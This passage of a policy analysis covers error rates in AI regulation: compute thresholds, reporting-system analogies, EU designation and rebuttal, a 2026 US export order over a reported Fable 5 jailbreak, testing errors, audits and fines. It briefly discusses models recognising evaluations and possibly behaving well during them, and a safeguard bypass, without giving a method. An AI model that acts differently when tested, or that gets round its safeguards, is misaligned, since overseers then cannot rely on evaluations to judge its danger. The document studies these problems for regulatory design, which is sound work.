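Payments are easy to split, but a developer can't split a training run in two and keep the same model, so this kind of avoidance should be less common with compute thresholds. It will also be harder to detect. Nershi could separate deliberate avoidance from coincidence because there were millions of trades, whereas three developers out of ten finishing slightly below 10^26 operations would be only weak evidence of avoidance. Incidents look easier to split than training runs. A company whose agents caused $1.5 billion of damage in one long campaign could report it as two incidents of $750 million, each below the figure in California's catastrophe category.

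### Breaches that didn't need reporting

Companies covered by European data-protection law are in a position closer to an AI developer's than banks are, because they must report their own failures rather than other people's conduct. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that suffers a personal data breach must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach falls below a threshold of risk to people. In Britain the regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

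James Dipple-Johnstone, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said in *CBI Cyber Security* (2018) that the office had received around 500 calls a week on its breach-reporting line since the law took effect on 25 May. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach did not meet the risk threshold for reporting.

This is a share of phone calls, not of the notifications the ICO kept on file. Organisations chose whether to phone, and those that were unsure had more reason to do so than those with an obviously serious breach. So a third may be too high an estimate of over-reporting overall. The figure also excludes organisations that wrongly decided not to report, so it does not measure missed reports.

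Dipple-Johnstone said some organisations over-reported to be transparent, some to manage what they saw as a risk to themselves, and others because they thought they had to report everything. He expected this in the first months of a new system and said the ICO would try to discourage it. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO Publishes First Annual Report Since GDPR's Implementation* gives 13,840 breach reports under the GDPR in 2018–19, up from 3,311 the year before. The new law had widened the duty to report, so the increase does not measure over-reporting, although the law firm says breaches had clearly been over-reported.

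Organisations also struggled with the 72-hour deadline, even though it is much easier to check than risk. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) cites figures, released by the ICO under freedom-of-information law, showing that organisations took more than 72 hours to report 7,340 of the 21,705 breaches they had notified since May 2018. Some organisations may have had good reasons, which the law allows for. Others may have misunderstood the deadline, since Dipple-Johnstone had to remind his audience that the law did not mean 72 working hours.

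A short deadline can also cause over-reporting. Laura Gillespie, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that organisations have little time to assess whether a breach is reportable. A company that hasn't finished its assessment after three days may file just in case. California's proposed 48-hour deadline for AI incidents could have the same effect.

The ICO's experience is some evidence that companies don't always classify their own failures as trivial. But the ICO could fine organisations, and it closed many thousands of incidents a year with advice instead of a penalty, so reporting was fairly safe compared with staying silent. A frontier developer in California might see that choice differently after the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI.

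A phone line like the ICO's would be easy to run for so few developers, but its error rate would be hard to measure. The ICO based its estimate of "roughly a third" on thousands of calls. If Cal OES received nine reports in a year and found three unnecessary, the rate would also be a third, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 percent.

### Cyber incidents that were not material

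Listed companies in the United States have also reported more than a standard required. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC created a heading for these disclosures, Item 1.05, in the form that companies use to announce major events.

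Some companies used the heading for incidents that they did not consider material or had not yet assessed. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to disclose that hackers had got into senior staff's email accounts, but said in the same filing that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations.

That May, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that oversees company filings, responded with a public statement asking companies to disclose such incidents under a different heading, Item 8.01, which covers voluntary announcements. He was concerned that investors would no longer be able to tell the material incidents from the others if both appeared under Item 1.05, but he didn't want to discourage disclosure. The SEC does not appear to have published a count of the unnecessary filings, so this episode shows that over-reporting happened but not how common it was.

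False positives would be hard to count because an incident's effects may not be clear when a company files. In February 2024, UnitedHealth filed under Item 1.05 after an attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, and said it had not determined that the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. An auditor who checked the filing in its first week might have marked it as a false positive, but the attack went on to disrupt payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country and cost the company more than $2 billion.

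AI regulators could copy the SEC's second heading, so that a developer could report an odd event early without conceding that it is serious, and move it to the mandatory category later. Developers would have less incentive to do this than listed companies have. A company that discloses a minor breach to investors can gain a reputation for candour, but California keeps individual incident reports confidential.

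### Deaths filed under other categories

American medical-device reports show that even a category as clear as death, which California's law also relies on, can go wrong.

Manufacturers and hospitals report adverse events involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They label each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else, and describe what happened. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared the labels with the descriptions. The researchers used software to search almost three decades of reports for phrases that suggested a death, then read a sample themselves. They estimated that tens of thousands of reports described a patient's death but carried another label, about a fifth of all reported deaths.

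The FDA reviews every report labelled as a death but not every report labelled as a malfunction. A death mislabelled as a malfunction may therefore go unreviewed, much as if it had not been reported.

Of the four systems, this one comes closest to a measured rate of misses, but it still covers only events that somebody reported. Some of the labels may also reflect a judgement about cause. A hospital might know that a patient died but believe that the pump at the bedside had nothing to do with it, and it is often hard to tell whether a device contributed. Developers applying California's injury conditions will face the same question, and the link may be harder to trace for a model than for a device in a patient's body.

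Manufacturers submit most device reports and have an interest in choosing the milder label. The study can't show how often they choose it for that reason rather than through carelessness or doubt about the cause. AI developers will have the same interest, and there are so few AI incidents that one wrong label could hide a large part of a year's evidence.

Lalani and colleagues could do their work because the FDA publishes the descriptions. Outsiders won't be able to repeat it in California, but Cal OES could do it internally. An official could categorize each incident from the developer's description, without seeing the category the developer chose, and Cal OES could record how often the two categories differed.

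## Case-by-case assessment and its own errors

An official who reads an incident description and chooses a category is assessing that case individually, and officials make mistakes too. A bright-line rule's errors justify abandoning it only if deciding each case on its facts would do less harm overall.

Suppose officials assess all 100 models in the earlier invented example, and judge 70 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones correctly. They miss 6 of the 20 dangerous models and raise 8 false alarms, for a total of 14 errors. The high compute line also made 14 errors, but 12 of them were misses, so the officials do better if a miss is worse than a false alarm. The lower line, with 2 misses and 22 false alarms, does better than the officials if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Officials also have to examine every model, whereas applying either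 line requires only each model's compute figure.

### When a rule is cheaper

The standard account of these costs is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow. Kaplow argues that writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard such as "drive safely", because lawmakers must decide in advance what the law should require in each situation. Under a standard, judges, officials and the people who have to comply do that work later, and repeat it for each case. If many similar cases arise, writing a rule once takes less work overall. If cases are rare or very different, much of the effort of writing a detailed rule goes into situations that never occur.

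Let *R* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, and let *s* and *r* be the costs of applying the standard and the rule to one case. With *n* cases, the rule is cheaper when *n*(*s* − *r*) is greater than *R*. As an invented example, suppose a good compute rule costs $12 million more to write than a standard, assessing one model under the standard costs $1.05 million, and checking one model's compute costs $50,000. The rule then breaks even after 12 models. If developers release six relevant models a year and the rule goes out of date in two years, it only just recovers its extra cost. A speed limit recovers its cost more easily because it applies to millions of journeys.

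On this account, two features of AI favour a standard. There are few cases, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and the cases vary because developers combine pretraining, reasoning training, distillation and tools in different ways. But the expense of each assessment favours a rule, as does the developer's need to know its duties before it starts training.

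Kaplow's premise that rules cost more to write doesn't fit the American compute thresholds very well, because the states spent almost nothing to reuse the figure from President Biden's order. A rule is expensive to write only if its drafters do the research needed to make it accurate. A legislature that skips this research saves money at the start, but its rule may produce more errors later.

Kaplow also separates when officials decide what the law requires from how detailed the law is. A rule can be complicated, and an official can apply a standard crudely. Comparing a one-number compute line with a thorough evaluation therefore mixes a difference in timing with a difference in detail. It would be fairer to compare the thorough evaluation with a detailed rule, perhaps a published formula that combined compute, test scores and number of users.

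A standard can also become more like a rule over time, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons for treating a model as dangerous. The next developer can then compare its own model with that one.

### Designation in Europe

The EU AI Act lets the Commission individually assess models below its 10^25 FLOP threshold and designate one as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to identify. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

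Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, the data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on tests, including how autonomous it is, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users

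Several of these criteria cover what a compute count leaves out. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Officials could use this power to cover a model such as Alder's distilled student, which a compute count misses, because tests could show that the student was nearly as capable as its teacher.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a developer can tell which facts matter but not how the Commission will balance them. It also includes a bright-line rule, under which the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

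A provider must wait at least six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider it, which is a long time when a model can become outdated within a year. The Commission also has to notice a model before it can designate it, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify anyone. Designation is therefore most likely to catch models the threshold missed if they have already attracted attention.

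### A classified test in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

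A threshold on a test score is itself a bright line, although a test score measures danger much more directly than training compute does. This line is unusual because the public can't see it. The government still has to do the work of drawing it, but developers lose much of the predictability that usually justifies that work. They keep some because they can ask officials whether a model qualifies, and officials can share their assessments.

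The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, the reviews would miss a cheap but dangerous model, however good the test was.

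The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participants. Outsiders therefore can't list all the models officials tested, let alone count the ones they judged wrongly.

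There are reasons for some secrecy. Semafor's columnist argues that an early look at new models could help the government with cyber offence and defence, work it would want to keep private anyway. A developer that knew the test questions could also train a model to pass or fail them. But these are mainly reasons for hiding the test rather than the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the American government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

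### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Two disputes in June 2026, before the framework was ready, showed the problems that case-by-case decisions can cause without published criteria. Anthropic had released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a limited group.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular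 frontier model.

The government's stated reason was that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon. If the partner was right, the public could use a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, and each day of delay gave attackers more time.

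Anthropic disputed the facts. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. If that is right, the order was a false alarm and treated models with similar capabilities differently. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders could not see the evidence.

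The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* relays a Financial Times report that the decision came after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks. Officials may therefore have been right both to impose the order and to end it.

Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that, according to a source who spoke to CNN, both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim cites a memo in which Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

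The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently even though their models had similar ability. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic led to a 19-day shutdown, while the White House's request to OpenAI led to about two weeks of restricted release. Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not, which could justify the difference, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell whether that was the reason. Gold also found confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge.

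The ban also affected customers, who could hardly have planned for an order that surprised the developer. The National Law Review warned companies that had built Fable into their products to expect interruptions, and Hashim reports that a legal technology startup called Legion sued the government over the ban.

A compute line would have been more predictable, but it could not have addressed this concern. A jailbreak depends on a model's safeguards, and Fable and Mythos had the same training compute because they were the same underlying model, so officials who want to treat them differently have to assess each one. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report, says the government aimed to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide release. In the same report, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the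 government choosing his customers. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process".

### How tests of a model go wrong

Whether or not an assessor publishes the criteria, the assessment depends on evidence about the model, usually from tests. A tester can underestimate a model by failing to bring out its full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. For example, a tester who withholds tools from a model such as o3 will report too low a score.

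Fable's safeguards are another example. Anthropic says that it, the American and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Days after the launch, the partner reported its bypass. Both findings can be true if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic says. Anthropic had also warned that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The failed attempts show that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but they don't rule it out.

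A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The study measured only recognition, so it doesn't show how often models change their behaviour as a result. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests, as Kaplan's warning about recent Claude models suggests.

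Small samples cause errors even with a cooperative model. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. A tester who tries 20 times will see no success about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). An attacker who tries 500 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. If a tester sees no success in *n* independent attempts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 20 attempts the limit is about 14 percent, which is far too high to be reassuring if the task is building a weapon.

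Tests can also overestimate danger. The answers may have been in the training data, or the test may leave out the defenders and alarms that a real attacker would face.

Turning a score into a decision adds another source of error. Suppose officials give each model 100 tasks and treat it as dangerous if it completes at least 50. Alder's model would complete 52 percent of these tasks in the long run, and Birch's would complete 48 percent. By chance, Alder's model will finish below the cutoff about 31 percent of the time, and Birch's will reach it about 38 percent of the time. Both will happen about 12 percent of the time, so officials will regulate the weaker model and exempt the stronger one. With 400 tasks and a cutoff of 200, the chance of a false alarm for Birch's model drops to about 23 percent, and more tasks would reduce it further.

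### Deciding who is disabled

No one has measured how often experts misjudge whether an AI model is dangerous, but economists have estimated how often American officials misjudge whether a person is disabled. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose health prevents them from working, and it decides each claim individually, with several levels of appeal.

Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, in *How Large are the Classification Errors*, estimate that about 20 percent of applicants who eventually received benefits were not disabled, and that 60 percent of those the agency turned down were disabled. That puts the precision of the awards at about 80 percent. Sensitivity depends on the share of applicants who received benefits, so the table applies the two estimates to 100 applicants at two invented award rates.

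| | 50 of 100 receive benefits | 70 of 100 receive benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled, receive benefits | 40 | 56 |
| Not disabled, receive benefits | 10 | 14 |
| Disabled, denied | 30 | 18 |
| Not disabled, denied | 20 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 70, or 57% | 56 of 74, or 76% |
| Total errors | 40 | 32 |

On these figures, individual assessment with appeals would still get about a third of cases wrong. But nobody can observe true disability directly. *How Large are the Classification Errors* uses data from people in a long-running health survey who applied between 1992 and 1996. It assumes that both the applicants' own reports and the agency's final decisions are noisy but unbiased signs of whether a person is disabled. If applicants tend to exaggerate, the 60 percent figure is too high.

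Officials also seem to have treated similar people differently. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* reports that in 2000, 65 percent of claims succeeded in New Hampshire and 31 percent in Texas. Applicants in the two states may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. The national rate also rose from 29 percent in 1982 to 52 percent in 1998.

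The economists then built a statistical rule from some of the objective health indicators the agency already used, and it made significantly fewer errors than the agency did. This is the strongest evidence here that a rule can beat individual judgement. But the economists judged their rule by the same assumption about true disability that they used to build it, and applicants had no chance to adapt their claims to the rule. AI regulators would also find such a rule hard to build, because they have very few past cases to learn from, whereas disability officials have many thousands.

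The agency already used a rule for part of the decision. Before 1978 it relied on vocational experts to say whether a claimant could find other work, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants inconsistently. The agency replaced much of their testimony with a table known as the grid. An official assesses how much physical work the claimant can do, then uses that result and the claimant's age, education and work experience to look up the answer in the grid.

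Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, challenged the grid after an official used it to reject her claim. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the grid. The law required the agency to assess Campbell's abilities individually, and it had done so. But the agency could decide once for everybody whether the national economy has jobs for people with given abilities, because that is a general question. Claimants could also argue that the grid didn't fit their circumstances.

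Like other bright-line rules, the grid can give similar people different results when they fall on either side of a cutoff. Campbell was 52, had a limited education and could do light work, so the grid classed her as not disabled. If she had been 55, with everything else the same, it would have classed her as disabled. The agency's regulations bar officials from applying the age categories mechanically in borderline cases, which restores some individual judgement where the cutoff is least fair.

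AI regulators could divide their work in a similar way. They could settle once how well a given test score indicates danger in models generally, but they would have to assess Fable itself to find out whether somebody can bypass its safeguards.

### How much care a decision deserves

More careful assessment reduces errors but takes time and money. The US Supreme Court gave a test for this trade-off in another disability case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his benefits and argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped paying him. To decide what procedure the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires, the Court weighs:

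- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost. The decision to stop his payments depended mostly on medical reports, which he could dispute in writing, and if he won at a later hearing he would get the missing payments back.

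The same test applies to an order like the one that shut down Fable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an order lasts 19 days and costs the developer $10 million a day, and that 30 percent of these orders are mistaken. A two-day review with written reasons would catch two-thirds of the mistakes, or 20 percent of all orders, without overturning any correct ones. Holding the review after issuing the order would shorten each shutdown found to be mistaken by 17 days, saving an average of $34 million per order, while holding it first would prevent all 19 days and save an average of $38 million.

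Holding the review first therefore saves only another $4 million, and it leaves dangerous models available for two more days in the 70 percent of cases where the order is correct. If a dangerous model does harm worth *h* a day, the delay adds an average of 1.4*h* in harm, so waiting is worthwhile only if *h* is below about $2.9 million. A government that fears a serious cyberattack could reasonably act first, but these figures also support a prompt review and written reasons afterwards, provided the review costs less than $34 million.

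American courts might not apply the *Mathews* test in this way to an export order, because they often defer to the government on national security. As a guide to AI policy, the test is also biased towards preventing false alarms, because it was designed to protect people from mistaken action by the state. A developer that is wrongly restricted can argue its case in court. The people whom a missed model might harm count only as part of the government's interest, and if officials decide to do nothing, there is usually no order for anyone to challenge.

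## Presumptions, two-stage screening and penalties

Lawmakers can combine a threshold with individual assessment. Officials can assess every model over the threshold, or only those whose developers object to being covered. The EU chose the second option for its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a provider whose model crosses it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

### Contesting the European presumption

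Suppose Elm plans a model that will need 2 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, Elm must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, Elm can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

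Elm could base its arguments on the Act's definition of systemic risk. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to areas such as health, security and fundamental rights. Elm could try to show that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones because Elm trained it inefficiently. It could also argue that few people will use the model, though that may stop being true after release. It is less clear whether Elm could rely on its safeguards, because they may belong to the product around the model, not the model itself.

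Elm has the burden of proof. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, and if the evidence is inconclusive, Elm loses. This is hard on Elm because tests can hardly prove that a model lacks an ability. Elm may also have to notify the Commission before it has a model to test, since providers estimate compute before the main pretraining run. Its arguments would then depend on forecasts, perhaps from smaller models. Regulators like compute partly because developers know it early, but the rebuttal is therefore due when Elm has the least evidence.

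Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. The presumption starts at the threshold, so the safer course is to comply while waiting, although a provider could argue that its model has no special status until the Commission rejects its arguments. If Elm complied and the Commission took eight months to accept its arguments, Elm would still have borne most of the compliance costs of a false alarm.

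If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as one with systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after the six-month wait. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, according to a summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*. An obvious new reason would be that rivals have overtaken the model, because the Act targets capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The wording covers designated models, so a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments were rejected may not be able to request a reassessment.

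No rebuttal, successful or not, appears to be public, but the threshold may still produce false positives. A provider with a harmless model might decide that complying is cheaper than arguing, or the Commission might be handling claims in confidence.

### What a rebuttal cannot fix

In the example with 100 models, the lower line covers 18 dangerous models and 22 harmless ones. Suppose the providers of 15 harmless models rebut the presumption, and the provider of one dangerous model also persuades officials that its model is harmless. The law then covers 17 dangerous models and 7 harmless ones. Precision rises from 45 to 71 percent, but sensitivity falls from 90 to 85 percent.

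A rebuttal can only exempt models from the law, so it can correct false positives but not false negatives. The two dangerous models below the line stay exempt, and their developers have no reason to object. To cover them, regulators need a lower line or the power to add individual models.

The Commission's power of designation serves this purpose and also covers models that providers should have notified but didn't. The scientific panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, regardless of compute, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk.

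Officials can then examine the model themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see what they tried. This is much better than a tester's access through a public product, and should reduce errors from weak elicitation. If officials appoint outside experts, they must check for shared ownership and for contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

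### Assessing only the models over the line

In a two-stage design, officials assess every model over the threshold without waiting for an objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It also recommends that lawmakers provide a way to update the threshold.

Suppose officials have a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that the test's errors are independent of the line's errors, so the test is as likely to catch a dangerous model above the line as one below it. The table shows average results for the same 100 models, so some figures are fractions.

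| | Lower line alone | Test on all 100 | Lower line, then test | High line, then test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, of 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| Harmless models caught, of 80 | 22 | 8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 81% | 36% |
| Precision | 45% | 69% | 88% | 97% |
| Assessments needed | 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 |

A dangerous model is covered only if both stages flag it, so the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Requiring both flags also removes most false alarms. The lower line catches 27.5 percent of harmless models, and the test wrongly flags a tenth of those, so 2.75 percent of harmless models end up covered.

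Testing the other 60 models would catch 1.8 more dangerous ones and add 5.8 false alarms. Even if tests were free, the extra tests would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At the invented price of $1.05 million per assessment from the last section, they would cost $63 million, or $35 million for each additional dangerous model caught. A government that fears a catastrophe might pay that, but it would probably get more from improving the test or lowering the line a little further.

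The last column matters for California, which has the higher line. CalMatters reports that the panel advising Newsom in November recommended requiring independent auditors to test AI models. Adding a test to a high line makes the system more precise, but in this example it lowers sensitivity from 40 to 36 percent. If California is mainly worried about missing models, it would have to lower its line too.

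### When the line and the test fail together

The 81 percent figure assumes that the line and the test miss dangerous models independently, which is probably wrong. Both the line and a general test might miss a specialised model of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe. Suppose the test still catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models overall, but misses the same two as the line. It would then catch all 18 dangerous models above the line, and the two-stage sensitivity would be 90 percent. If both of the test's misses were above the line, sensitivity would be 80 percent.

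False alarms can overlap as well. A large model may look alarming on a test because it is good at everything, even if it adds little to any real danger. If all 8 of the test's false alarms were among the 22 harmless models over the line, the second stage would clear fewer of those 22. If both kinds of error overlapped completely, sensitivity would be 90 percent and precision 69 percent, the same as testing all 100 models but with 60 fewer assessments.

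Overlapping misses are a bigger problem for designation. A regulator that looked for the two missing models by running the same test below the line would find neither. It would need a different kind of evidence, such as incident reports or an alert from an expert in the field.

The test could also be less accurate for models above the line than it is on average. If larger models are better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, the test might catch only 70 percent of the dangerous models above the line, and two-stage sensitivity would fall to 63 percent.

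### Statements, audits and whistleblowers

Developers' own statements are the easiest evidence of compliance to obtain, and SB 53 relies heavily on them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years so that an investigator could later compare the two versions.

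Random audits would make a false statement riskier. If officials audited one developer in ten each year, and an audit found 80 percent of violations, a violator would have an 8 percent chance of being caught in a given year and about a 34 percent chance over five years. Tax agencies audit at random because they can't examine everyone, but a regulator could examine all five to ten American firms at the frontier. Illinois will require a yearly audit of each large frontier developer.

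Employees can reveal violations that an auditor wouldn't find. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The committee's analysis lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The November panel would bring contractors back and add former employees.

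The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people the law protects. If 20 people know about a violation, all are protected, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). If the law protects only 5 of them and the others stay silent, the chance is 23 percent. The real gain from protecting more people is probably smaller, because colleagues share loyalties and a fear of losing their jobs, so their decisions are rarely independent.

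### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. A legal summary on Mondaq calls them the first American framework for regulating who may audit AI.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI. Auditors can't audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at that company in the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The registry should open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

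SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Once designated, they must report regularly on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The incentive is legal protection. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Treating a passed audit as evidence of care, but not as conclusive, seems right, because otherwise the court would have to accept any mistake the auditor made.

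An audit provides stronger evidence when the auditor is independent. Suppose 80 percent of companies comply with their safety frameworks, and auditors pass 95 percent of those that comply and 30 percent of those that don't. A company that passes then has a 93 percent chance of being compliant. If auditors want repeat business and pass 60 percent of the noncompliant companies instead, that chance falls to 86 percent, not much higher than the 80 percent an outsider would assume without an audit.

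Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are already "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The November panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer pick their own. It also suggested licensing auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any that isn't independent or competent. Its proposed surcharge on auditors' fees, which would pay for public computing, fits a voluntary system less well because it would discourage companies from buying audits.

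### When a fine deters

A developer that breaks a rule may save money or release a model sooner. Let *G* be what it gains, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the state detects the violation and imposes the fine. A company that cares only about money will comply if:

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a violation would gain a developer $500,000, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million deters it only when the chance of detection is above 50 percent. A single fine can't deter a violation that would gain more than $1 million, even if detection is certain. A developer just over California's revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

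The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million. The table shows the chance of detection above which each maximum fine deters, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Gain from the violation | California, $1 million | EU, company with $500 million turnover | EU, company with $20 billion turnover |
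|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | Cannot deter | 33% | 0.8% |
| $50 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 8.3% |

California could narrow the gap by counting several violations, such as one for each document a developer failed to publish. But frontier developers below the revenue threshold face no penalty (*F* = 0), however good detection is.

The condition leaves out other reasons to comply, such as reputation, staff opinion and the threat of lawsuits. It also assumes that regulators never fine an innocent company. If *q* is the chance that a compliant developer gets the same fine by mistake, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*, because compliance no longer protects the developer completely. With *p* at 60 percent and *q* at 15 percent, a $1 million fine deters only violations that gain less than $450,000, so the $500,000 violation is profitable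 again. Regulators are more likely to make such mistakes with vague duties than with clear ones, which is a reason to attach the largest fines to the duties that are easiest to check.

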